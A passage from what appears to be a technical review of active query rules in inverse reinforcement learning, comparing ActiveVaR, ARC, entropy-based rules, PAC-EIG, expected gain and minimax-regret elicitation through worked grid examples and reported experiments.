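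The rule also ignores penalties that no policy can avoid. Brown and colleagues show this with a small grid of white, green, yellow and blue cells, where the learner has seen one move from white into green. They compare ActiveVaR with a rule by Lopes, Melo and Montesano that queries the state with the highest action entropy. Both rules first query the white cell at the bottom right. The entropy rule then selects another cell beside blue, while ActiveVaR selects a cell beside yellow. Every route from the rightmost cells passes through blue, so the best policy and the learned policy both incur the penalty for blue, and it cancels out of the loss. The learner may still be very unsure how bad blue is, but finding out would not improve its choices there.

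### Rare losses beyond the quantile

Because a quantile ignores the size of the losses beyond it, ActiveVaR can choose the wrong question even when its samples are perfectly accurate.

Suppose a learner has drawn 100 equally likely reward functions and can ask about three states. Each state offers two actions, and an answer in one state gives no information about the others. In state A, the learned policy loses 1 under 50 of the reward functions. In state B it loses 10 under 8, and in state C it loses 100 under 2. It loses nothing under the rest. The table uses point estimates, so the 95% VaR is the 95th smallest loss.

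| Criterion | A | B | C | State selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over which action is best, in bits | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.14 | A |
| 95% VaR | 1 | 10 | 0 | B |
| 99% VaR | 1 | 10 | 100 | C |
| Mean loss | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 | C |
| 95% CVaR | 1 | 10 | 40 | C |

Entropy ranks A highest because the learner is completely uncertain which action is best there, although a mistake would lose little reward. The 95% VaR ranks B highest. It gives C a score of zero because the policy makes no mistake there under 98 of the 100 reward functions.

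Suppose the expert never errs and the threshold is 0.5. The learner asks about B, then A, and then stops because the VaR of the only remaining state, C, is zero. The two answers reduce the mean loss by 1.3, but a mean loss of 2.0 remains when the learner starts work. It would have done better to ask about C first. The answer has a 98% chance of confirming the current choice, but the 2% chance of correcting it reduces the mean loss by more than asking about A or B would.

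Raising the quantile level to 99% fixes this example, but a disaster under one reward function in 200 would still not affect the score. CVaR has no such cut-off, so a bigger loss in C always raises C's score. Brown leaves queries based on CVaR to future work.

The number of samples can also change which state the learner asks about. ActiveVaR can use the one-sided confidence bound of Brown and Niekum in place of a point estimate. With 100 samples, that bound is the 99th smallest loss, so the learner would ask about C instead of B. With 1,000 samples in the same proportions, the bound is the 961st smallest loss, which is zero in C, so the learner would ask about B. The smaller sample leads to the better question only because the allowance for sampling error happens to reach the losses under the two extreme reward functions.

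### Marking a run instead of supplying an action

People can find it awkward to name the right action in an isolated state, especially if they don't know what movements the robot can make. In the second form of ActiveVaR, the learner finds the state with the highest VaR as before, then follows its learned policy from that state for a fixed number of steps. The expert divides this run into good and bad segments. The learner adds the labels to its data, samples the posterior again and repeats. Because the VaR measures the loss from following this policy from this state, the expert sees the behaviour that might be causing the loss, including any later mistake within the run.

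The labels need their own model of the expert. ActiveVaR takes it from Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, who reuse the softmax probability $P(a \mid s,R)$ that the expert would choose the action:

$$P(\text{good} \mid s,a,R) = P(a \mid s,R), \qquad P(\text{bad} \mid s,a,R) = 1 - P(a \mid s,R)$$

Suppose the robot crosses the mud from the south and the expert marks the first move as bad. With β = 1, that label has probability 0.98 if the mud is costly and 0.27 if it is harmless, so it multiplies the odds of costly mud by 3.7. A good label would have divided them by 40. Cui and Niekum expect good labels to be more informative in general, because most states have more wrong actions than right ones, so a bad label rules out one action but leaves several possibilities.

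The formula has a flaw when several actions are equally good. In the west cell, going up is optimal whether or not the mud carries a penalty, so a careful expert would mark it as good either way, and the label should not change the learner's beliefs. But the formula treats the label as a demonstration of going up, which is less likely if the mud carries no penalty, because going right is then just as good. The learner would therefore raise the probability of a penalty from 50% to 65% without any evidence. That inference is valid for a demonstration, where the expert chose up over right.

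### The price of predicting the answer

Cui and Niekum developed the critique format for their own algorithm, ARC, which selects runs by information gain. ARC works out in advance how each possible answer would change the posterior, a computation that ActiveVaR avoids.

For each move in a candidate run, ARC samples the posterior as if the expert had marked the move good, and again as if the expert had marked it bad. It measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each result and the current posterior, and weights each divergence by the probability of that label. It then adds the more likely label to its provisional data and goes on to the next move. The run's score is the sum over its moves, with a discount of 0.9 per step because later scores depend on more guessed labels.

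Searching every sequence is infeasible because four actions over eight steps allow 65,536 of them, so ARC takes its candidates from the best policies for sampled reward functions. This also keeps the sequences intelligible, whereas one built greedily from the most informative moves might go back and forth between two cells. Even so, an eight-step candidate needs 16 extra runs of the sampler, and each step of the sampler solves a planning problem.

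This format lets the expert provide many labels with few marks. In Cui and Niekum's 8 × 8 grids, an eight-step run needed two dividing marks on average, which gave the learner eight labels. ARC reduced policy loss faster per unit of effort than the entropy rule, which queried the expert for individual actions. That comparison counts one dividing mark as the same effort as one demonstrated action, and a program with access to the true reward supplied all the answers. For people, placing a mark might take more or less effort than demonstrating an action, and Cui and Niekum left a user study to later work.

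One of their illustrations, a 5 × 5 grid with five features, also shows why learning about the reward is different from improving the policy. The learner asked for four labels on single actions:

| After query | Entropy of the reward distribution | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 231.58 | 32% |
| 2 | 159.88 | 28% |
| 3 | 151.70 | 24% |
| 4 | 150.42 | 0% |

The second query reduced the entropy far more than any later one but lowered the loss by only four percentage points. The fourth barely changed the entropy but eliminated the remaining loss. This pattern makes a loss-based rule attractive, though it comes from a single small grid.

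When Brown and colleagues compared the two algorithms directly, ARC nevertheless learned more from each query. The test used 8 × 8 grids with 48 continuous features and runs of eight steps. ActiveVaR came second and random selection third. The computing times were in a different order:

| Method | Average time for one iteration |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.0015 seconds |
| ActiveVaR | 0.0101 seconds |
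| ARC | 865.6993 seconds |

ARC took more than 14 minutes to do what ActiveVaR did in a hundredth of a second. The ratio is about 86,000, or nearly five orders of magnitude, but the paper's conclusion and Brown's dissertation both give the saving as three orders of magnitude, without explaining the difference. The reported times may cover only the choice of a query. Even the random method has to update its posterior after each answer, which means solving thousands of planning problems, and 1.5 milliseconds seems far too short for that. If sampling the posterior adds most of a second to every method, the full ratio would be close to 1,000, but this is a guess.

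Either way, ActiveVaR is the more practical choice when a person is beside the robot, waiting for the next question. It seems more processors could speed up ARC, since different candidate runs could be scored on different machines, although Brown and colleagues say they would not help because ARC's inference is sequential. ARC's better use of each answer could be worth the computation when the expert has other work to do during the delay. Cui and Niekum suggest that a robot in difficulty might contact a remote call centre, and an operator who handles many robots could help others while one prepares its question.

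### How much better than random questions

For queries that ask for a single action, Brown and colleagues again used 8 × 8 grids with 48 random features and drew the true weights at random. Over 20 queries, ActiveVaR reduced the average policy loss faster than random selection or the entropy rule.

The advantage over random selection was much smaller for critiques. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the dense features. When every cell has some amount of all 48 features, an answer anywhere carries information about all 48 weights, so few questions are useless. In the mud grid, by contrast, only one cell gives a clear answer about the only unknown weight.

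They therefore ran another test with sparse features. They chose a grid where one feature had a positive weight and all the others had negative weights, and where the robot could start from only a few informative cells. ActiveVaR's lead over random selection was much larger in this grid, averaged over 10 runs. In a similar grid with a barrier, where the robot could start anywhere, random selection needed on average 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

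That figure is best read as what ActiveVaR can save under favourable conditions. The researchers designed the sparse tests to highlight the difference, and the barrier test measured worst-case loss, which the rule is meant to reduce. One would expect a ratio of roughly 3.45 if 29% of the states were worth asking about and ActiveVaR always found one of them. The saving could be far greater in a large task with few dangerous situations, provided the features describe the danger and it has enough weight in the posterior to affect the quantile.

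### Driving and setting a table

The driving test had no true reward, so it could only show which questions the rule produces. The learner's car travelled along a three-lane road at twice the speed of two other cars, and could move left, move right or stay in its lane. Brown and colleagues drove it from a keyboard, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. They then sampled starting positions at random and looked at those with the highest 95% VaR after 5, 10 and 20 steps of demonstration. As intended, the questions shifted with more demonstration towards rarer situations and corner cases that the driving had not covered. The test did not measure whether answering them made the car safer, or compare them with questions chosen by another rule.

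The table-setting test did measure errors. A robot had to learn where a person wanted an object, with the reward for placing it at position $x$ given by

$$R(x) = \sum_i w_i \, e^{-\lVert x - c_i \rVert^2 / \sigma_i^2}.$$

Each term is a smooth bump centred on a point $c_i$, and its weight $w_i$ makes positions near that point attractive or unattractive. The researchers put one bump on every object and nine more at evenly spaced points on the table, so the weights could favour positions near an object, such as a bowl, or in the middle of the table. In one task, the robot had to put a vase in the centre of a table without setting it on any of four other objects. In the other, it had to put a spoon in a bowl among six distracting objects.

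In this task, each query is a new arrangement of the table. The robot generated 50 arrangements by moving one object at random, and for each it found the best position under its most probable reward. It then measured the distance from that position to the best position under each sampled reward and took the 95% VaR of those distances. The expert showed where the object should go in the arrangement with the highest VaR.

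Over 100 trials, with each learned reward tested on 200 random arrangements, these questions led to smaller placement errors than random questions did for both objects. The VaR also stayed above the actual worst placement error and came closer to it with each demonstration. The demonstrations were synthetic, so the researchers did not have to move real objects for every query. They later checked the learned weights on a physical robot.

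Measuring loss as a distance makes the threshold easy to understand, because a user can ask for an error of less than two centimetres. But it discards the reward's information about which errors matter. An error of two centimetres still leaves a vase in an acceptable place, but it can leave a spoon on the table instead of in the bowl. A user who cares about the difference would have to set a separate tolerance for each task.

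### Beyond small grids

All of these tests used tasks in which sampling reward functions takes fairly little compute. In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues combined ActiveVaR with their fast approximate posterior in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task with continuous states. The learner began with one expert run. For each question, it selected one of 100 candidate starting states, and the expert flew 10 steps from there. ActiveVaR and a rule based on information gain about the reward both did substantially better than random selection, averaged over 10 repetitions.

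This is the best evidence so far that the rule can work outside small, fully listed state spaces. It is weaker evidence about rare dangers, because the 100 candidates came from expert data. A competent pilot seldom gets into the worst situations, so the learner had little chance to ask about them, even if their VaR was high.

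## Risk, uncertainty and information gain compared as query rules

The oldest rule for choosing queries in inverse reinforcement learning predates ActiveVaR by nine years and does not consider policy loss. With this rule, the learner asks about the state where it is most uncertain what the expert would do. Later rules estimate how much an answer would improve the policy, or how much it would reveal about the reward or the policy's mistakes. Small examples show how each of these rules, including ActiveVaR, can waste queries.

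### Uncertainty about the expert's policy

*Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) proposed the oldest rule, policy entropy. The learner samples reward functions from the posterior and computes, for each one, the probability that the expert would take action $a$ in state $s$. It should ask about $s$ if these probabilities vary widely, since if they were all about the same, it would already know how the expert treats that action.

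To measure the spread, Lopes and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal bins and find the share $\mu_{sa}(k)$ of samples in each bin. A state's score is the entropy of these shares, averaged over the actions:

$$\bar H(s) = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a}\sum_{k}\mu_{sa}(k)\log \mu_{sa}(k)$$

The entropy is zero when every sample falls in the same bin and highest when the samples fill the bins evenly.

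The rule works well when the expert's answer in one state gives information about other states. In one test, the states were 21 points on a line from −1 to 1, and the reward peaked at an unknown point. The learner queried the expert at 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, which is close to a binary search. In a 15 × 15 grid with one unknown goal cell, the rule needed about a third as many expert actions as random selection.

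In a 10 × 10 grid with a separate unknown reward in every cell, it had no visible advantage. Lopes and colleagues concluded that no rule can do much better than random selection when the rewards of different cells are independent. That now looks too pessimistic, because in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), a rule based on information gain clearly beat random selection on a 7 × 7 grid with independent rewards. Even when rewards are independent, the value of a move depends on the cells it leads to, so an answer in one cell gives some information about its neighbours.

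### Known actions, unknown margins

A learner can know which action is best and still be unsure how strongly the expert prefers it. In their paper on PAC apprenticeship learning, Bajgar and colleagues used a two-state example to show that policy entropy can fail to distinguish this uncertainty from uncertainty about which action is best. In the first state, which we call "settled", one action pays either 5 or 7 with equal probability, and the other pays 1. In the second, "open" state, each of two actions independently pays 3 with probability 90% and 2 with probability 10%, so either could be better. With β = 2, policy entropy is 1.0 bits in the settled state and 0.860 bits in the open state, so a learner that queries the state with the highest entropy asks about the settled one, where it already knows the best action.

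But these scores leave out the bins. In the settled state, a softmax expert takes the better action with probability 0.9997 if that action's reward is 5 and 0.999994 if it is 7. The score of 1.0 comes from treating these as two different policies. With ten bins, the number Bajgar and colleagues used for this rule in their experiments, both probabilities fall in the top bin and the settled state scores zero. Separating them would take nearly 3,000 bins. The open state still scores 0.860, because its possible probabilities, 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88, fall in different bins. So the rule Lopes and colleagues proposed correctly chooses the open state here.

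The objection does hold for smaller margins. If the better action in the settled state has a reward of 1.5 or 2.5, the expert takes it with probability 0.73 or 0.95. Those probabilities fall in different bins, so the settled state scores 1.0 again. Comparing the optimal policies for the sampled rewards, instead of the softmax policies, would give every state with a known best action a score of zero. But the score would still not reflect how much reward a wrong action loses or how likely the robot is to reach the state.

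### The jail

Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed a related rule in 2023 for learners that ask for whole runs. It scores a starting state by summing action entropy, the uncertainty about the expert's next action, over the states the expert would probably visit. If several actions are equally good, a softmax expert chooses among them at random, so action entropy stays above zero however much the learner knows. Policy entropy doesn't have this flaw.

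Bajgar and colleagues built an environment that exposes this flaw. Their 6 × 6 grid has a goal worth 100, three types of obstacle with unknown penalties, and a "jail" cell that the robot can never leave. All five actions have the same result in the jail, so the expert picks each with probability 20%. Every step of a run that starts there therefore has the highest action entropy that five actions allow, log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. A learner that queries by action entropy asks only for runs from the jail, which teach it nothing useful. Learners that used information gain found an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 repetitions.

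A designer could exclude the jail from the queries by hand, but a milder form of the problem is harder to remove. In 8 × 8 grids with random rewards, the action-entropy learner made good progress at first but largely stopped improving after about 50 queries. By then it was repeatedly querying states where several actions were about equally good.

Information gain avoids this by subtracting the part of the entropy that comes from the expert's own randomness:

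$$I(a; R \mid s) = H(a \mid s) - \mathbb{E}_R\big[H(a \mid s, R)\big]$$

The first term is how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second is how unpredictable it would be to a learner who knew the reward. In the jail both are 2.32 bits, so the gain is zero. In the south cell of the mud grid, after the two original demonstrations, the answer's entropy is 1.57 bits. The expert's randomness accounts for 1.11 bits, and the remaining 0.46 is what the learner can expect to find out about the mud. The formula also correctly gives a smaller expected gain in the settled state than in the open one, at about 0.00015 bits (with the settled state's original payoffs of 5 and 7) and 0.085 bits respectively.

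Bajgar and colleagues call the rule that maximises this quantity Reward-EIG (expected information gain). For each candidate starting state, the learner samples reward functions, simulates expert runs under each, and compares how probable each run is under the reward function used to simulate it with how probable it is on average. This takes many simulations. In the workshop paper, Bajgar and colleagues matched the plain method with about half as many by concentrating them on states that still had a good chance of scoring highest.

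A run of expert actions, 8.8 steps long on average, taught the learner more than a single action did, but less than the same number of separately chosen actions. Runs are therefore the better choice only when the expert finds a run easier to give than that many separate answers.

Reward-EIG is the natural choice for someone who wants to learn the reward itself, such as a biologist studying what a mouse in a maze wants. It can waste queries when used to train a robot, because it may keep selecting queries to determine exactly how bad a hazard is, long after the robot has learned to avoid it.

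### Expected gain in policy value

If the purpose is a better policy, the learner can try to predict how much better each answer would make it. Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011), in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, call this expected myopic gain:

$$\text{EMG}(s) = \sum_a P(a \mid s)\,\big[V_a(\pi_a) - V_a(\pi)\big]$$

Here π is the current policy, $\pi_a$ is the policy the learner would adopt after answer $a$, and $V_a$ is the average value from the robot's current state under the posterior that includes $a$. Asking a question does not change the best policy's value, so the gain equals the expected fall in mean policy loss.

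Suppose the robot in the mud grid is about to start from the south. The learner assigns a 65% probability to mud being costly and plans to go round it. If the expert also goes round, the learner keeps its plan and gains nothing. If the expert crosses (probability 27%), the learner switches to crossing and expects to gain 1.49. The expected gain from asking is therefore 0.27 × 1.49 ≈ 0.40, two thirds of the current mean loss of 0.60.

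A question in the west is worth 0.26, even though the robot cannot lose anything there and ActiveVaR scores the cell zero. From the west, the mud is no quicker than the dry route, so an expert who enters it anyway is almost certainly unharmed by it. ActiveVaR has this limitation in general because it selects the state where the policy could lose most, and the best evidence about that loss may come from another state.

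Expected gain has the opposite limitation, because it is computed only one answer ahead. After the expert has gone round the mud twice in the south, the learner assigns 96% probability to the mud being costly. Crossing is the better plan only if that probability is below 34%, and one crossing by the expert would lower it only to 38%. A third question in the south therefore has an expected gain of exactly zero, although two crossings in a row would change the plan. Asking in the west still has a small expected gain of 0.012, because a step into the mud from there would lower the probability to 24%.

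Cohn and colleagues compared this rule with policy entropy, using the version based on optimal policies. In a 21 × 21 grid, a program that knew the true reward answered the questions, and the learner had to identify that reward among 2,500 candidates. The result depended on the discount factor:

- At γ = 0.2, only rewards near the starting cell matter. Expected gain chose questions that helped there, while policy entropy did about as well as random selection.
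- At γ = 0.99, policy entropy overtook expected gain on the fourth and fifth questions. The best single question at each step does not always make the best sequence.
- At γ = 0.999, expected gain led again. The robot spends so long near the goal that a brush with the puddle hardly matters, and expected gain concentrated on the goal.

Expected gain takes far more computation than policy entropy, because the learner must plan a new policy for every possible answer. In a driving simulator with infinitely many possible states, where the learner can only score a random batch, policy entropy evaluated each candidate about 200 times faster. It found better questions when the learner had less than about three seconds per question, because it could examine more candidates. With more time, expected gain found better questions. A hybrid did at least as well as either at every time limit. It used policy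 entropy to rank 16 candidates and spent the remaining time computing the expected gain of the most promising ones.

*Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) also criticises expected gain for the amount of computation it needs, and Bajgar and colleagues say that minimising expected loss directly takes a prohibitive amount. This objection is fair for whole runs, since even five steps with five actions allow 3,125 action sequences, but it seems overstated for single actions. An 8 × 8 grid with five actions has 320 combinations of state and answer. A learner that reweights its existing samples for each answer, instead of drawing new ones, would have to solve 320 planning problems, while PolicyWalk may solve thousands just to sample the posterior. Bajgar and colleagues did not include expected gain in their experiments, although it is the most direct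 rival to the rule they propose.

### When the loss comes from a later choice

The main objection to ActiveVaR is that it can attribute to one state a loss caused by the policy's mistake in another. Bajgar and colleagues show this with another two-state task. At the entrance, one action gives a reward of 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the exit. At the exit, one action gives 10 and the other −10, and both end the task. The learner is given these reward values but not which action gives which, and it picks at random. The discount factor is 0.9.

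The best policy earns 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 from the entrance and 10 from the exit, while the random policy earns zero on average from either. The policy loss is thus 11 from the entrance and 10 from the exit, whichever way round the rewards are. The VaR has the same values at every level, and ActiveVaR asks at the entrance. If the expert's answers are always right and the robot is equally likely to start in either state, the losses are:

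| | From the entrance | From the exit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | 11 | 10 | 10.5 |
| After asking at the entrance | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |
| After asking at the exit | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The revised version of Bajgar et al. gives the starting average as 6 + 10γ, but its terms sum to 6 + 5γ, which is 10.5 at γ = 0.9. Asking at the exit reduces the loss by 9.5, compared with 1 for asking at the entrance. ActiveVaR makes the wrong choice whenever γ is above 0.8.

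In this task the mistake has little effect. After the answer at the entrance, the exit has the highest VaR, so the learner asks there next and its loss falls to zero. The order matters only if the expert answers just one question or if the threshold lies between 2 and 10. With a threshold in that range, asking at the exit first would have been enough.

A longer route makes this problem worse. If ten entrances lie in a row before the exit, each with its own choice between 2 and −2, the loss is 16.5 from the farthest entrance and falls with each step towards the exit. ActiveVaR starts at the farthest entrance and asks about all ten minor choices before it reaches the choice at the exit, which matters most. Asking for whole runs would avoid this, because a run from any entrance continues through the exit and shows the expert's choice there as well.

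### From policy loss to immediate loss

To fix this, Bajgar and colleagues score states by immediate loss, the value lost by one choice if every later choice were optimal. The random policy's immediate loss is 2 at the entrance and 10 at the exit. They point out that ActiveVaR could also use immediate loss and would then query the expert at the exit, but they did not test this version.

Small immediate losses everywhere guarantee a small policy loss. The loss from a state is the immediate loss there plus the discounted loss from the next state. If no immediate loss exceeds Δ, and $L$ is the largest policy loss from any state, then

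$$L \le \Delta + \gamma L, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L \le \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.9, the policy loss is at most ten times the largest immediate loss. To keep the policy loss below 0.1, the learner can aim for immediate losses below 0.01 in every state.

The "PAC" in the new rule, PAC-EIG, stands for "probably approximately correct". A policy meets this standard if, with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, its loss averaged over starting states is below a tolerance ε. This is nearly the same as requiring a low VaR, so PAC-EIG and ActiveVaR have similar targets and differ mainly in how they choose questions.

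For every state and every alternative action, PAC-EIG sorts the current policy's immediate loss relative to that alternative into one of three classes:

- *correct*, if the alternative is no better;
- *approximately correct*, if it is better by less than (1 − γ)ε;
- *not correct*, if it is better by at least that much.

The learner then queries the expert at the state where it expects the answer to be most informative about these labels. It can estimate this informativeness by labeling each of its posterior samples, averaging the expert's action probabilities over samples with the same label, and checking how well the labels predict the expert's action.

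A simpler rule would seek information about the total loss, but a learner can know its loss exactly and still not know how to reduce it. Suppose a safe action pays 0, and two others pay 50 and −100, though the learner does not know which is which. It sensibly takes the safe action and certainly loses 50. There is no uncertainty about the loss, so a rule that seeks information about it would never ask, even though one reliable answer would gain 50. PAC-EIG does ask, because it labels each alternative action separately and does not know which of the two is the better one. (ActiveVaR would ask too, since the VaR is 50.)

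The labels have their own drawback, because they barely reflect the size of a loss. Bajgar and colleagues write that PAC-EIG would choose the exit in the two-state task if ε were large enough, but under their definition even a small loss gets a different label from no loss. For a policy that fixes one action in each state, an answer at either the entrance or the exit settles one evenly balanced label, whatever ε is. PAC-EIG favours the exit only because a softmax expert errs less when more is at stake.

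A second version of the rule accounts for how often the learned policy visits each state. In the journal text by Bajgar and colleagues, the rule multiplies the information from a single-state question by the discounted number of visits. In the two-state task this is 0.5 for the entrance and 0.95 for the exit, so the weighted rule asks at the exit. In the revised text, the rule instead multiplies each immediate loss by the visits before assigning the labels. Either way, the learner stops asking about states its policy never reaches, where a mistake adds nothing to the expected loss.

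### A guarantee of 2.4 trillion queries

PAC-EIG comes with a proof that it eventually produces a policy that meets the standard. The argument has four steps:

1. If the policy has more than a δ chance of losing at least ε, some state must have at least a δ/|S| chance of an immediate loss of (1 − γ)ε or more, where |S| is the number of states. Otherwise the chances would not add up to δ.
2. In that state, one particular alternative has at least a δ/(|S|(|A| − 1)) chance of being better by that margin, where |A| is the number of actions. The policy's own action has at least a 1/|A| chance of being best, because the learner always takes the action most likely to be optimal.
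3. These two possibilities predict different behaviour. If the alternative is better by the margin, a softmax expert chooses it at least $e^{\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$ times as often as the policy's action. If the policy's action is best, the expert chooses it at least as often as the alternative. The answer must therefore carry some minimum amount of information about the labels.
4. The labels have finite entropy to begin with. Dividing it by the minimum gain per answer limits the expected number of questions.

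The result is

$$\frac{4\ln 3\;|A|^3(|A|-1)^4\,|S|^2}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}.$$

For 64 states, 4 actions, ε = δ = 0.1, β = 2 and γ = 0.9, this bound is about 2.4 trillion queries. The experimental grids have a fifth action, staying put, which raises the bound to about 15 trillion. The earlier journal text gives a smaller bound, about 235 billion for the four-action case. In the experiments, tens of queries were often enough.

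Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight. Part of the excess comes from assuming the worst case at every step, and the rest comes from the difficulty of learning from noisy experts. When one action is better by only 0.01, an expert with β = 2 chooses it 2% more often than the other, and telling this expert from an indifferent one takes tens of thousands of answers. With a perfect expert, one answer in each of the 64 states would be enough.

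This bound is no use for planning a project, but it does show that PAC-EIG cannot get stuck in a jail, because some query always yields information until the policy is good enough. Bajgar and colleagues present it as the first such guarantee for active learning from imperfect experts. The 2013 work on generalised binary search had already bounded the number of queries for a different active algorithm with noisy answers, so the claim to be first is safest if limited to guarantees on policy loss.

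### The rules in the same grids

Bajgar and colleagues tested the rules in two kinds of random grid, each with 16 different sets of rewards. The two kinds differed mainly in where the robot could start. The learners began without demonstrations, and a simulated softmax expert answered with one action at a time.

In a 10 × 10 grid with only two starting states, weighted PAC-EIG was clearly best. By the 50th query, its true policy loss had reached zero, and the posterior probability of a loss above 0.1 had fallen below 10%. ActiveVaR and Reward-EIG reduced reward uncertainty about equally well, but both left a higher policy loss. Unweighted PAC-EIG performed about as well as those two methods. The advantage therefore came from ignoring states the robot would not visit, and information gain alone contributed little. ActiveVaR might do as well with the same weighting, but the experiments did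 not test this.

In the 8 × 8 grid, where the robot could start in any cell, ActiveVaR performed about as well as both new rules. All three left a lower policy loss than policy entropy, action entropy or random selection. Reward-EIG reduced policy loss about as well as the rule designed for that purpose, presumably because nearly every reward matters when the robot can start anywhere.

The tests were small, the expert followed the learner's model exactly, and the learner knew β. But the result for ActiveVaR deserves some weight because it comes from researchers who were promoting a different rule. They also found that the choice of rule barely affected computing time. Sampling the posterior took between 5 seconds and 5 minutes per query, and scoring the states added a negligible amount. ActiveVaR's speed, which made it attractive next to ARC, is therefore no advantage over PAC-EIG in grids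 of this size.

The tests with whole runs did not include ActiveVaR. The 2026 Lunar Lander experiment did use it to choose starting states for runs, but Bajgar and colleagues did not conclude whether it or Reward-EIG was better.

The same paper suggests that the quality of the posterior can matter as much as the query rule. In random grids, three learners, each with a different method of estimating the posterior, used Reward-EIG to request up to 30 runs of five steps. The new approximation almost matched an accurate sampler. The learner with the older, overconfident approximation stopped improving after 10 queries despite using the same query rule, because its uncertainty estimates no longer responded properly to the answers.

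### Choosing a rule for a task

The results on the two random grids suggest that the choice of rule should depend on where the robot will operate. A delivery robot that always leaves from the same depot will never visit most of the states it could ask about, and ActiveVaR in its published form may still ask the expert about them. The weighted version of PAC-EIG suits this robot better. For a household robot that people may switch on anywhere, ActiveVaR seems about as good as the newer rules. It is also easier to interpret, because its score is an amount of reward the robot might lose, while a score in bits does not show whether the robot is safe.

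PAC-EIG can do worse than ActiveVaR when the possible losses differ in size. In the earlier example with three states, the policy had a 50% chance of losing 1 in A, an 8% chance of losing 10 in B and a 2% chance of losing 100 in C. With an expert who never errs and equal visits to all three states, PAC-EIG gives them the same scores as entropy does, so it asks about A first and C last. ActiveVaR with a 95% quantile starts with B. Expected gain starts with C, which has the highest mean loss.

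Expected gain therefore looks like the best of these rules for a task with rare but severe losses and single-action questions, with policy entropy as a filter if time is short. However, policy entropy also ranks C last, so filtering with it could remove the one question that matters.

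## Maximum regret as the criterion for other kinds of question

The rules compared so far all use a posterior, so the learner needs a prior and a model of the expert's mistakes. A designer who trusts neither can keep an unweighted set of possible reward functions, remove those that the expert's answers contradict, and judge a policy by its maximum regret, which is its largest loss under any reward function still in the set. In the earlier example with states A, B and C, the largest possible losses were 1, 10 and 100, so a learner using maximum regret asks about C first, even if the loss of 100 has a probability of one in a billion. Value-at-Risk, the probabilistic alternative, leaves out the least likely large losses.

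Researchers have used maximum regret, or something close to it, to choose questions that do not ask for an action. The expert may instead judge whether a reward exceeds some number, pick the better of two paths, identify which side effects are acceptable, or perform the task in an environment the learner has picked.

### Minimax regret and maximin

If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of remaining reward functions, the maximum regret of a policy π is

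$$MR(\pi, \mathcal{R}) = \max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \big[V^*_R - V^\pi_R\big],$$

where the values are averages over the starting states. The *minimax regret* of the set is the smallest maximum regret that any policy can achieve:

$$MMR(\mathcal{R}) = \min_\pi MR(\pi, \mathcal{R}).$$

Suppose the robot in the mud grid starts from the south and knows only that the penalty for mud is between 0 and 5. Crossing can lose up to 3.29 and going round up to 1.71, so going round is the better fixed choice. Choosing at random is better than either. If the robot crosses with probability 34%, its expected loss is at most 1.13, whatever the penalty.

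*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) applied this criterion to tasks with unknown rewards. Most earlier work on robust planning used *maximin*, which picks the policy whose worst-case value is highest. Maximin can be too cautious because it ignores how much better another policy might do. If the penalty for mud is at most 1.8, crossing is worth between 7.2 and 9, and going round is worth 7.29. Under maximin, the choice is to go round, which avoids a possible loss of 0.09 but risks losing 1.71.

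Minimax regret is harder to compute. The learner has to find the smallest δ, and a policy π, such that

$$V^{g}_R - V^\pi_R \le \delta$$

for every remaining reward function $R$ and every rival policy $g$. There are infinitely many such constraints, but only a few of them matter. Regan and Boutilier find those few by alternating between two problems:

1. The *master problem* finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret against a short list of reward functions and rival policies.
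2. The *adversary's problem* takes that policy and finds the reward function and rival policy that make it lose most.
3. If this loss is no larger than the master problem's figure, the policy is optimal. If it is larger, the new pair joins the list and the process repeats.

In the mud grid, the robot might start with the policy of crossing. The adversary then picks a mud penalty of 5 and a rival policy that goes round, for a loss of 3.29. Solving the master problem now gives the policy of going round, and the adversary picks harmless mud and a rival that crosses, for a loss of 1.71. With both pairs on the list, the master problem's solution is the 34% mixture, and the largest loss the adversary can find is 1.13.

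The adversary's problem takes most of the computing time, because it has one yes-or-no variable for every state and action. Regan and Boutilier also tried a faster version that lets these variables take fractional values. Its error was well below 10% on average and did not grow with the size of the task. But it can miss the worst reward function, so its figure is a lower bound on the true minimax regret. A learner that uses this figure to decide when to stop may stop too early.

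### Asking whether a reward exceeds a number

Regan and Boutilier start with an upper and a lower limit on the reward for each state and action. Their learner asks whether a given reward is at least $b$ (a *bound query*). It sets $b$ halfway between the limits, so either answer halves the gap. People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, but the question can instead take the form of a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

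In the mud grid, the first question is whether the penalty for crossing the mud is at least 2.5. If it is, the learner can stop asking, because going round is the best policy whenever the penalty is more than 1.71. The maximum regret is then zero, although the penalty could still be anything from 2.5 to 5.

With many unknown rewards, the learner also has to choose which one to ask about. Regan and Boutilier compared two rules. The first asks about the reward with the largest gap between its limits. The second multiplies each gap Δ by a number of visits:

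$$\max\{f(s,a),\, g(s,a)\}\;\Delta(s,a)$$

Here $f$ is the discounted number of times the current policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $g$ is the same count for the adversary's policy. If neither policy ever collects a particular reward, narrowing the bounds on that reward cannot change the difference in value between the two policies.

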